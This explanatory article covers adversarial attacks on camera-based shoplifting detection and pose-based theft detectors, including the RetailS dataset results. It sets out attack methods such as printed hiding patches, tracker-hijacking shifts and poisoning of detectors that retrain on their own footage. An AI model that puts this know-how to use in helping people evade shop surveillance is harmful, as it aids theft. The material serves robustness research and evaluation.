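# Adversarial examples against camera-based shoplifting detection

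## How shops detect theft with cameras, and how learned models are fooled

Camera-based shoplifting detection uses computer-vision models to search a shop's video for signs of theft and alert staff. Shops have had cameras for decades, but they record far more footage than anyone can watch, so retailers want software to watch it. Some systems analyse how shoppers move, and others recognise the products they pick up. Unmanned stores, which have no cashiers, also use product recognition to work out what each customer owes.

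These systems use learned models, which get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned models can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and since 2019 they have tested it on the kinds of model that shops use. A theft alert rarely depends on one model and one picture, so how much the effect matters in a shop depends on how the models are combined.

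### From camera to alert

Suppose a shopper takes a bottle from a shelf and puts it into a bag.

A camera records a scene as frames, each a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) worked with a US shop whose six indoor cameras recorded 15 frames a second at 1080 by 720 pixels. Each frame therefore contains about 2.3 million numbers, and a four-second gesture spans 60 frames.

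A person detector processes each frame and outputs a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score for each box. It considers many more boxes than it reports. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. YOLO gives every candidate box a presence score, for how likely it is to contain an object, and a class score, for the kind of object. It then combines the two scores, deletes near-duplicate boxes and drops any box that scores below a cut-off. If a person's score is below the cut-off, the detector doesn't report them, even if a human viewer can see them plainly.

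The detector's boxes are not linked from one frame to the next, so a tracker gives each person an identity number and tries to keep it the same across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains the common method, as used in self-driving cars. The tracker predicts where each known box should appear next from its past position and speed, then pairs the predictions with the new boxes that overlap them best. It uses two counters to tolerate the detector's mistakes. A new track starts only after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames, and an old track is kept for a while after its box disappears, so a shopper can keep the same number even if the detector loses them for three frames behind a display.

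The designs differ from this point on. A product-recognition system uses an object detector trained on merchandise to identify and locate the products in a picture of a shelf, trolley or checkout. Other software can then compare these products with the bill.

A video classifier takes a short run of frames and outputs a label, such as "concealment" or "normal shopping", with a score. Developers usually train it on recordings of both, but recordings of theft are scarce. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, avoids that training by using a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A detector, a tracker and a pose estimator run on every frame. Simple rules then select the shoppers whose behaviour near the goods merits a closer look, and the vision-language model receives a few frames from the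 preceding seconds for those shoppers only. It returns "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal", with a confidence figure, and either of the first two triggers an alert. Yagersew calculates that the rules cut calls to the vision-language model 240-fold compared with analysing every frame.

Yao and colleagues instead use an anomaly detector, which learns from normal shopping alone. A pose estimator locates 17 body points, including the wrists, elbows and hips, in the image of each tracked person. Over successive frames, these positions form a pose sequence. The anomaly detector takes 24 frames of the sequence at a time, or 1.6 seconds, and scores how far the movement departs from what it learned. The pose sequence leaves out the bottle and the bag and records only the body's movement. This protects privacy, which is one reason for the design, but it also means that pocketing a phone and pocketing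 a chocolate bar may produce much the same pose sequence.

All of these methods produce a score or a verdict, which a threshold or a fixed rule turns into a decision. An anomaly score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of theft. Lowering the threshold catches more thefts but also flags more innocent people. Yao and colleagues choose their threshold with a measure that penalises false alarms, because too many of them overwhelm staff. On recordings of real thefts, their scores perform only somewhat better than guessing. Their system took about 20 seconds from end to end with six camera pipelines running at once, and the shopper may be in another aisle by then.

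Yagersew points out that each layer filters the output of the one before, which reduces false alarms. But the filtering also loses real thefts. If four stages each pass on 95% of real thefts and their misses are independent, the chain catches 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the detector draws no box around a person, the tracker can't follow them and the pose estimator can't measure their pose, which is why so much attack research targets the detector.

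### How small changes fool a model

*Apples or avocados?*, an introduction by the security firm NVISO, describes a Belgian supermarket's trial of a register that photographs fruit on the scale and identifies it. It presents a hypothetical attack in which pen marks on a mango make the register report grapes. Anyone can confuse a camera by covering it, but the shape of these marks would be based on how the model processes images.

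Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a hardly perceptible change, and that they could compute the change by maximising the network's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give what has become the standard form:

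maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and S is the set of changes the test allows, for example those that change no pixel's value by more than a small amount ε. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attack leaves θ fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Mądry and colleagues combine the two in one problem, in which the defender looks for the θ that keeps the loss low even under the attacker's best δ.

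An attacker who has the model can find δ by computing the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps and bring the result back into S after each one.

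A toy classifier with invented numbers shows why changes this small can matter. It distinguishes avocados from apples in greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the 10,000 products and labels the picture "avocado" if the total is above zero. Half the weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05. One picture of an avocado gives a total of +2, which the logistic function converts to 88% confidence.

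Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is less than three steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital picture. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 5, from +2 to −3. Confidence in "avocado" falls from 88% to 5%.

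Random noise of the same size would have far less effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. With only 100 pixels and the same weights, the attacker could also move the total by just 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that, for n inputs with an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each one stays tiny.

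The one-step attack also worked on real data. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had a 1.6% error rate before the attack and a 99% error rate after it. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, but people can still read digits altered that much.

Researchers dispute how far this account explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from a normal picture to its adversarial version. The line crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The toy example shows how small coordinated changes can add up, and it is exact for linear models, but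 it does not fully explain why the attacks also work on deep networks.

### From pixels to printed patches

The attack on the avocado picture assumes that the attacker can set every pixel value in the image file. Someone in a shop can only change what is in front of the camera, which then produces those values.

A printer reproduces some colours badly. The pattern turns, shrinks, bends and passes through shadow as its carrier moves, and the camera blurs fine detail and adds noise. These distortions erase a change of three brightness steps, and even larger changes often fail. Jia and colleagues describe earlier work in which adversarial examples worked across a sequence of digital images but failed in most of the sequence when tested in the physical world.

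In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) confined the change to one small area of the image and let it be as strong as they liked there, rather than trying to keep it invisible. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled an image of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it gave the label "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues note that an attacker need not hide the sticker, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who did notice it might take it for art.

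The same patch worked against different backgrounds because they had optimised it over many pictures and placements at once. Later work on object detectors adds two terms for the trip through printer and camera. In general form, for a patch meant to hide something:

minimise over p: average of D(A(p, x, t)) + α · V(p) + β · C(p)

Here p is the patch, and A pastes it into a training picture x after a random transformation t, which shifts, rotates and resizes the patch and changes its lighting. D is the detector's score for the object that the patch should hide. Lowering D is equivalent to raising the detector's loss, so this is the earlier formula with a new set of allowed changes.

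Averaging the score over different conditions makes the patch more robust. Suppose one candidate patch lowers the score to 0.05 when it faces the camera but leaves it at 0.90 from the side, while another lowers it to 0.30 from both angles. The first works better facing the camera, but the second is the better candidate overall because its average score is 0.30 rather than 0.475. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which attacks a newer type of network, still averages over much the same list of rotations, sizes, distortions, lighting changes and noise.

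V measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a smooth pattern scores low. Smoothness matters because, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), cameras capture sharp jumps between adjacent pixels poorly, so an effect that depends on them is lost. C measures how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. The factors α and β set how much weight V and C have relative to the main goal.

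Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this recipe against a person detector. They froze the detector's weights, then repeatedly pasted the current patch onto photographs of people, measured the remaining detection scores and passed the error back through every step to the patch's pixels. A hiding patch can attack the presence score, the class score or both. They found that lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. A patch made by lowering both scores together ended up looking like a teddy bear. Lowering the presence score alone hid people most reliably.

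The extra terms that make a pattern robust also restrict its design, so it is usually less effective on any single digital picture than an unrestricted pattern. The average covers only the conditions the designer simulated. When the patch made by Thys and colleagues failed, it was mostly because it sat away from the position they had used in training.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

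An attack's success rate means little without the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, which security researchers describe in a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same elements to classify attacks on machine learning. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model.

An attacker in a shop may want a detector to miss a product or a person, report something that is not there, or mistake one product for another. Na and colleagues call these hiding, creating and altering. Altering is much harder than hiding because hiding only has to lower a score, while altering has to keep the bounding box in place, suppress the true label and raise a chosen false one from near zero.

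NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The toy attack was white-box because it used the sign of every weight. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption but defends it as a worst-case test, which is fair as long as the result isn't treated as a forecast. Even the usual black-box assumption gives the attacker more access than a shopper has in many shops. Na and colleagues let their black-box attacker see the detector's outputs, but in a shop that sends alerts to staff, a shopper sees neither scores nor alerts.

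Transfer links the two settings. An attack transfers when it is made against one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in 2013, when the same change fooled a second network trained on different pictures. The toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a second avocado classifier has weights of the same size and also scores the original picture at +2. If 80% of its weights have the same sign as the first model's, the old attack lowers its score by 3 and still fools it. If only 60% match, the score drops by 1 and the answer stays "avocado".

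In practice, patches also transfer unreliably to models they were not optimised on. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, where it had to be much larger than in simpler white-box attacks to work reliably. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app whose model they had no access to, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The patches of Thys and colleagues did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different architecture.

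### A wrong frame, a missing alert, an unnoticed theft

An attack's success can mean three things. A frame error is a wrong output from one model on one frame or short clip. A missed alert is a theft for which the whole system raises no alarm. An unnoticed theft is one that nobody at the shop notices by any means. Most attack papers measure frame errors, which are easily mistaken for missed alerts or unnoticed thefts. For example, Thys and colleagues present their results as the share of a surveillance system's alarms that a patch would avoid, but they counted people detected in photographs.

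A detector can fail in many frames without causing the system to miss an alert. Jia and colleagues studied a typical tracker on 30-frame-a-second driving video, which keeps a track for 60 frames after its box disappears. An attack that only erases boxes must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames, which they estimate requires a success rate of at least 98% per frame. If frames were independent, even a 98% rate would produce 60 straight successes only about 30% of the time, and a 90% rate would do so about once in 550 tries.

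Frames are not independent, and failures cluster. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports an attack on pedestrian detectors that caused an older YOLO model to miss a median of about 11 frames in a row, and at most about 29, in simulated video. The attack also disrupted trackers, though its success rate fell to about 29% against one that uses information from earlier frames. The paper equates sustained detection failure with disruption of the whole surveillance system, but this does not necessarily hold in a shop, where several more stages follow detection.

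Tracking does not solve the problem either. Jia and colleagues also built an attack on the tracker itself. It replaces the true box with a slightly shifted one, so the tracker computes a false speed and follows a nonexistent object in the wrong direction. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three attacked frames, while attacks that only erase the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. A 2023 study of self-driving cars, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found a similar gap when it tested attacks in a complete driving loop. None of the representative earlier attacks caused a collision or a traffic violation, while attacks designed around the whole system were much more effective. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) likewise conclude that single-frame tests cannot establish how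 robust a surveillance system is over time and across several sensors.

The driving numbers do not apply directly to shops. In driving, a tracker's predicted box is good enough for a second or two, because the system mostly has to establish that another car is still there. Theft detection depends on what the hands did during those seconds, which a predicted box does not show. Frame errors at the wrong moment could therefore harm theft detection more than the 60-frame figure suggests. They could also expose the attacker, because an anomaly detector flags departures from normal movement, and a garbled pose sequence may well look abnormal.

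Staff may still notice a theft that triggers no alert, and many shops also have door tags, scales or people reviewing video. An alert can also fire without anyone acting on it in time. Many alerts are missed with no attacker involved. On 86 clips of acted shoplifting, Yagersew's vision-language model missed 35, which Yagersew attributes to the few frames it received from each. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that shops catch shoplifters in only about 2% of cases. The effect of an adversarial patch has to be measured against this baseline. A detector's miss is most likely to become an unnoticed theft in an unmanned store that relies on cameras alone, where a missed product may never reach the bill and no cashier is there to see it.

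## Detecting shoplifting from body pose: the RetailS study

The damage an attack can do depends on how well the detector works without one. Much of the public evidence on detecting theft from body pose comes from RetailS, a dataset that Yao and colleagues published in March 2026. It covers one US shop and contains thefts acted by researchers and thefts by real shoplifters. The best detector did well on the acted thefts but poorly on the real ones.

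### One shop, ten days

Most earlier theft datasets used actors. Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025) describe one such dataset in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*. Its 900 videos show boys who were told to steal putting items into their pockets, shirts, jackets or college bags in front of a single camera. RetailS extends PoseLift, Rashvand and colleagues' own dataset, which has 43 real shoplifting incidents from a US shop.

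RetailS has three parts. The first is 19,971,589 frames of normal behaviour, which six cameras recorded during opening hours over ten consecutive days. The second is 898 thefts that researchers staged in the same shop, in front of 15 different shelves and with other customers around. The third is 53 real thefts, which the shop's security team supplied from two years of recordings. The thieves hid goods in their trousers, in hoodie pockets, under jackets and in bags. A typical theft, acted or real, lasts 25 to 35 frames, or about two seconds.

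The dataset contains only pose sequences. Yao and colleagues filled in missing body points by interpolating between frames and smoothed each movement over eight frames. They also restricted the data to areas around the shelves that the cameras see well. This is reasonable for building a dataset, but it makes the test easier than monitoring a whole shop, because thefts in poorly covered corners never count as misses.

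### How a movement gets its score

The strongest of the three detectors they tested on acted theft is STG-NF, which Hirschorn and Avidan (2022), in *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection*, designed for general surveillance. A normalising flow is a reversible function f that maps each pose sequence x to a point f(x) in another space. Training adjusts f so that normal sequences land close to a centre μ, with fewer and fewer of them further out, as in a bell curve. The score of a new sequence is its log-likelihood:

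log p(x) = constant − ½‖f(x) − μ‖² + log |det(df/dx)|

The middle term penalises distance from the centre. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Without that correction, a movement that lands 1 unit from the centre loses 0.5 and one that lands 3 units away loses 4.5. The difference of 4 makes the second movement e⁴, or about 55, times less likely under the model. The formula does not refer to theft, so STG-NF can detect it only to the extent that thieves move unusually.

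If several people are in a frame, the frame takes the score of the most abnormal one.

Another approach measures how well a network can rebuild a movement. *Shopformer* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre et al., 2025) compresses a pose sequence into a few short codes and trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce them. The transformer trains only on normal shopping, so it should reproduce theft badly, and the size of its error is the anomaly score. Hirschorn and Avidan object to this approach in general because such networks often learn to rebuild abnormal movements just as well as normal ones.

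### From acted thefts to real ones

The main measure is AUC-ROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random theft frame as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Yao and colleagues also report AUC-PR, explained below. These are the results, in per cent, for the three detectors after training on RetailS:

| Detector | Acted theft, AUC-ROC | Acted theft, AUC-PR | Real theft, AUC-ROC | Real theft, AUC-PR |
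|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG-NF | 87.24 | 86.60 | 63.22 | 38.44 |
| SPARTA | 74.93 | 72.42 | 58.23 | 34.97 |
| TSGAD | 51.99 | 51.87 | 62.16 | 38.32 |

STG-NF scores 24 points lower on real thefts than on acted ones. On real thefts, it ranks the pair wrongly about 37 times in 100. TSGAD does better on real thefts than on acted ones, but its results on acted thefts were close to guessing, so the improvement doesn't show that it is a good detector.

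All these figures are rough because there were so few real incidents. If the 53 incidents are independent and are compared with about as many normal cases, the standard error is around 5 points. The one-point gap between STG-NF and TSGAD on real theft is well within that error, but STG-NF's 24-point fall is too large to be chance.

Yao and colleagues attribute the fall to drift in cameras, shop layout and shopper behaviour. Their other results make some simpler explanations unlikely. Real and acted thefts last about equally long. Real thieves most often hid items in their trousers, but STG-NF scores 87.90 on acted trouser thefts, about as high as on any other kind. Real thefts cluster around three of the cameras, but when Yao and colleagues trained and tested STG-NF on one camera at a time, its scores on those three were close to its average. The fall may also come from acting, since a researcher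 asked to hide a bottle may move differently from someone afraid of being caught, and the data can't separate this effect from drift.

Training on more footage of normal shopping barely improved detection. The RetailS training set has 374 times as many frames as PoseLift's, but training STG-NF on it instead raised the model's AUC-ROC on real theft only from 61.35 to 63.22 and slightly lowered it on acted theft.

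STG-NF's AUC-PR of 38.44 looks worse than random. AUC-PR averages precision, the share of flagged frames that really show theft, over all levels of recall, the share of theft frames that the detector flags. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of theft frames in the test. Yao and colleagues list 1,933 theft frames among the 4,365 in their real test set, so a random ranking would score about 44.

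On those frames, however, the figure is impossible. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that some combinations of precision and recall cannot occur at a given share of positive cases. A related limit ties AUC-PR to AUC-ROC:

AUC-PR ≥ (4/9) / (½ + k(1 − A))

Here A is the AUC-ROC as a fraction and k is the number of normal frames per theft frame. (The limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because precision equals r/(r + kf), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.) With A = 0.6322 and k = 1.26, AUC-PR can't be lower than 46%. Every real-theft AUC-PR in the study is below its limit. Either the evaluation used different frames, less than a third of which showed thefts, or AUC-PR was calculated in a non-standard way. The 44% is therefore not a valid baseline for the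 38.44, and AUC-ROC is the safer guide.

The earlier results on PoseLift's 43 real thefts are in the same range, with AUC-ROC scores of 67.46 for STG-NF and 69.15 for Shopformer. Shopformer's equal error rate was 0.38, meaning that at the threshold where its two error rates match, it misses 38% of theft frames and flags 38% of normal ones. Its lead over STG-NF is unreliable. Rashvand and colleagues tried eight sizes for Shopformer's internal codes, and AUC-ROC ranged from 61.84 to 69.15. PoseLift's training set contains no theft, so they must have compared the sizes on test data, and choosing the best one inflates the reported score. Scores in the sixties don't support the PoseLift paper's claim that pose-based methods "achieve high detection accuracy".

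RetailS does not measure commercial detectors, which may do better or worse. According to Yagersew, most of them rely on a single model trained on the vendor's own data.

### From scores to alerts

Both sets of real thefts contain a far higher proportion of theft than a shop would see. PoseLift's test set has 43 theft sequences and 19 normal ones, so flagging every sequence as theft would be right 69% of the time. Nearly everyone in a shop is innocent, so a detector with the same error rates would produce a larger share of false alerts there.

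In an example with invented numbers, a shop has 10,000 visits, and 50 of them involve theft. The detector catches 60% of the thefts and flags 10% of the honest visits. It raises 30 true alerts and 995 false ones, so about one alert in 34 is right.

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula, which in these terms is:

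precision = 1 / (1 + (honest visits ÷ thefts) × (false-positive rate ÷ share of thefts caught))

The first ratio is 9,950 ÷ 50 = 199 and the second is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, so the precision is 2.9%. For half the alerts to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could flag only 0.3% of honest visits.

These invented rates are more favorable than the measured ones. A detector that catches 60% at a 10% false-positive rate would normally have an AUC-ROC of at least 75%, well above STG-NF's 63% on real theft. Shopformer's error rates are per frame, so they don't apply directly to whole visits. If they did, the same shop would get 31 true alerts and about 3,800 false ones. At 15 frames a second, a ten-minute visit has 9,000 frames, which gives many chances for a false alarm unless the system requires several high scores in a row.

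Ordinary behaviour can trigger false alarms. In one PoseLift clip, STG-NF gave a person abnormal scores for walking past a shelf and looking at it, and then for taking a phone out of a pocket. Alerts like these take up staff time, and each one could lead to a wrongful accusation.

In the example, even if every thief used a perfect attack, evasion could hide at most the 30 thefts that the detector now catches, because it already misses the other 20.

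### Robustness of pose-based detectors

STG-NF doesn't receive the colour or texture of clothing, so a printed pattern can't affect it directly the way it could affect a video classifier that processes pixels. But the person detector and pose estimator do process pixels. In Hirschorn and Avidan's system, the pose estimator and tracker have 83 million parameters and STG-NF has about 1,000, so almost all of the learned parameters are in components that process images. Clothing designed to fool person detectors, such as the camouflage in *AdvTiles* (2026), could therefore interfere with the system before STG-NF receives any data.

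If the system misses a person, it has no pose sequence to score, but a garbled pose sequence could trigger the alarm rather than prevent it. Hirschorn and Avidan list badly extracted poses as one cause of false anomalies.

Most published attacks bypass the camera and alter the joint positions directly in the data. They target action recognisers, which choose among labels such as walking or waving, rather than anomaly detectors. Chen, He and colleagues (*QCLR*, October 2026) showed that small changes of this kind can badly degrade three widely used recognisers that learn from unlabelled recordings. They assume that a device extracts poses on site and sends them to a remote server, and that the attacker tampers with the data on the way. A shop with that design has a network security problem, which an attacker could not exploit by wearing unusual clothing in front of the camera.

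Chen and colleagues' defence, QCLR, rounds each joint coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and does something similar to features inside the network. If an attacker changes a coordinate from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A change from 0.34 to 0.36 is the same size but still has an effect, because the second value rounds to 0.4. Rounding also removes the gradient that many attacks follow. This alone is weak protection, because an attacker can approximate the missing gradient, as Chen and colleagues do to train the network. However, they also tested attacks that need no gradient, and report much better robustness against both types.

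In June 2026, Chang, Zhou and colleagues published a stronger attack in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*. It alters movements with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned what natural human motion looks like. The attack uses only the recogniser's label and keeps adjusting the movement until that label is wrong. Averaged across four recognisers, it succeeded 100% of the time on one dataset and 99.82% on another, and it reached 100% on a third. The recognisers on the first dataset had a defence called randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input to reduce the effect of small changes. An older attack designed for skeleton data succeeded only 34% of the time on that dataset.

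An attack counts as successful here if the label changed and the movement still looked natural, even if the movement no longer showed the original action. Chang and colleagues steer the movement towards another action's label, so some of the recognisers' "errors" may be correct labels for a movement that really had changed. This matters for theft because the attacker still has to get the bottle into the bag.

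Researchers have long asked whether attacks that alter pose data would also work through a real camera. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) presented the first attack on recognisers that treat the skeleton as a graph of connected joints. It also rendered the altered movements as computer-generated video, which still caused errors. *SkeletonVis* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for visualising how attacks mislead the pose detector, which is the more relevant target for anyone who can only change what the camera sees. None of these works attacked a theft detector through a shop's cameras, so the near-perfect success rates are weak evidence of what a shopper could do.

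Ordinary pose errors may be a better guide to daily performance. *Less is More* (2026) tested a skeleton recogniser with some joints missing for the whole clip. When the missing joints were marked as missing, losing eight lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Accuracy dropped sharply when the gaps were filled with made-up positions that were treated as real. With positions copied from a neighbouring joint, it fell from 86% with three missing joints to 71% with eight. With zeros, it fell from 77% to 53%.

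RetailS also fills gaps and passes the filled-in values on as normal data. It interpolates from the same person's position in nearby frames, which gives a much better guess than a zero but works only for short gaps. Yao and colleagues argue that their scores already reflect the occlusions and tracking errors of a working shop because their data contain them. That's fair for natural noise, but they didn't inject any camera failures or attacks.

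Newer anomaly detectors take the quality of the pose into account. In *STEP* (August 2026), Micorek, Koziński and Possegger weighted each sequence by the pose estimator's confidence and reached an AUC-ROC of 90.1% on UBnormal, a synthetic surveillance dataset. *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds a similar correction to existing detectors. The correction raised average AUC-ROC from 75.18 to 79.06 for frames with the least reliable poses, and from 76.92 to 79.43 for those with the most reliable poses. It can't restore missing joints. If low-confidence sequences count for less, an attack that lowers confidence might also make an alarm less likely, depending on how the detector applies the weights.

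### Retraining on the shop's own footage

Shops move their shelves and customers change their habits, so a detector trained once goes out of date. Yao and colleagues retrain theirs every half day or every day without anyone labelling the new footage. The current detector scores incoming movements, and those scoring below a fixed threshold are presumed normal and go into a buffer. A training job retrains the detector on the buffered movements, and the new version replaces the old one in the shop.

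Retrained detectors outperformed the originals in 91.6% of the study's comparisons, and half-day updates worked better than daily ones. Updating STG-NF took 3.5 minutes with half a day of data and 7.3 minutes with a full day. According to the paper's abstract, every update finished in under 30 minutes, but updating TSGAD with a full day of data took 65 minutes.

This method is vulnerable because the detector selects its own training data. If it misclassifies a theft as normal shopping, the theft enters the buffer, and the next version is trained to treat that movement as normal. Someone might also cause this on purpose by feeding the system misleading behaviour over time, an attack that security researchers call data poisoning.

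Accidental poisoning probably does little harm. In the invented shop, the 20 missed thefts would end up in a buffer with 8,955 honest visits, making up about 0.2% of the total. When Hirschorn and Avidan mixed 5% abnormal examples into STG-NF's training data, its AUC-ROC fell by less than 3 points. Those examples were not chosen to mislead the model, though, so the result is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning. The amount of footage also limits the harm, since half a day in the RetailS shop produces about a million frames and one concealment takes up around 30 of them.

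Yao and colleagues describe three safeguards. They keep the threshold fixed so that the standard can't gradually loosen, mix in one known abnormal sample for every nine normal ones, and update only at set intervals to prevent rapid swings. They also pool footage from all six cameras before each update so that one busy aisle doesn't dominate.

The fixed alert threshold protects less than it seems to, because retraining changes which movements reach it. If a new version of the model has learned to treat some way of hiding goods as normal, the score for that movement falls below the threshold and triggers no alert. Yao and colleagues kept the threshold fixed because the false-positive rate swung considerably when they recalibrated it after each update, although AUC scores improved by 1 to 2%.

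The role of the abnormal samples is less clear. Yao and colleagues describe them both as a stand-in for rare theft in the video stream and as a way to keep the detector's decision boundary stable. In the pseudocode, the system mixes them with new footage, scores the batch and adds all of it to the training buffer if the score is low enough. Taken literally, the pseudocode adds thefts to the data the detector learns as normal. The samples also come from existing test data, so any improvement on acted theft may be partly an artefact. The real thefts stayed out of training, so they are the cleaner test. If the pseudocode is accurate, the gains are decent evidence that the method tolerates random contamination, but Yao and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning.

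The same filter could work against some honest customers. Suppose a customer walks with crutches, and the detector scores that movement as abnormal because it was rare in the training data. The filter then keeps the customer's visits out of the buffer, so the next version of the detector doesn't train on them, and the fixed threshold flags the customer again on the next visit.

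## The 2019 smart-store paper and attacks on video classifiers

Nassar, Itani and colleagues (2019) linked adversarial examples to shop theft in *Shoplifting Smart Stores using Adversarial Machine Learning*, a six-page paper for AICCSA, a computer systems conference. The paper's bibliographic record doesn't describe its method or results. In *Segmentation Fault*, Al Bared and Nassar (2021) summarised it in one sentence, saying it showed how adversarial patches may help people shoplift from smart stores. Neither source identifies the target model, the test data or the success rate, so the 2019 paper can't serve as evidence that such an attack works in a shop.

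*Segmentation Fault* is about defence. It builds on ML-LOO, a method for spotting altered pictures. ML-LOO blacks out one pixel at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. In a normal picture, a few pixels on the main object have a large effect and most of the background has almost none. The effects tend to vary more widely across the pixels of an adversarial picture, and a second classifier learns to detect such pictures from that difference.

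The method is slow because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 passes through the classifier, so Al Bared and Nassar blacked out whole regions instead. In one version, this cut the time for 128 pictures from about 45 seconds to 1.4 seconds, while the AUC for detecting the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fell slightly, from 82.9 to 81.4. At that speed, the check could just keep up with the six cameras in the RetailS shop, which together record 90 frames a second, but only if each frame were as small as the test pictures.

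Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. Almost no frame in a shop is adversarial, so most warnings from a check with an AUC of about 81 would be false. Al Bared and Nassar also tested the check only on attacks against the original classifier, not on adaptive attacks that try to fool both.

### How a video classifier processes a clip

A printed patch like those Na and colleagues tested for unmanned stores has to fool an object detector, which processes one frame at a time. A video classifier instead processes several frames together. *Suspicious Behavior Detection on Shoplifting Cases for Crime Prevention* (Martínez-Mascorro, Ortiz-Bayliss and colleagues, 2020) describes one for shops, meant to detect behaviour that comes before a theft so that staff can step in early.

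Its basic component is a filter that covers a 3-by-3 block of pixels in three consecutive frames. The filter multiplies each of the 27 brightness values by a learned weight and adds up the products. It repeats this for each block in the clip.

Suppose a filter has weights of −1 for the first frame, 0 for the second and +1 for the third. If nothing moves, the first and third frames cancel and the total is zero. If a pale hand passes in front of a dark shelf and the brightness of the block rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the total is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The filter responds to change between frames, which a single-frame filter can't measure.

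The classifier has four layers of such filters. The filters in the first layer cover three frames, and because each layer works on the output of the one before, those in the fourth cover at least nine. Two final layers turn the result into a label, "suspicious" or "normal".

The clips came from UCF-Crime, a public collection of 1,900 surveillance videos. Martínez-Mascorro and colleagues cut the shoplifting videos before an ordinary viewer would start to suspect something, so the clips show neither the theft nor any obvious preparation for it. That left 60 suspicious clips. They added 60 normal ones, then doubled the total by mirroring each clip.

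The researchers tried many combinations of clip length and resolution, and ran the best ones 30 times each. The configuration they highlight uses ten greyscale frames of 80 by 60 pixels and averaged 75% accuracy. That is only 8 points better than labelling every clip "normal", which would have scored 67% because the test set had two normal clips for every suspicious one. On a balanced set, where guessing scores 50%, the same configuration averaged 73%. The 75% is the share of all clips that the model labels correctly, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of coming thefts that the model identifies.

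Even the 73% may be too high. The suspicious clips all came from shoplifting videos and the normal clips came from other videos, so the classifier could have scored well by recognising the type of scene or camera. The paper also doesn't mention keeping each clip and its mirror image in the same set, so the test set may have contained mirrored copies of training clips.

Martínez-Mascorro and colleagues did not test their classifier against attacks. If it does rely more on the scene than on the shopper's behaviour, even an unintentional change in lighting could cause it to misclassify a video.

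### The problem of timing

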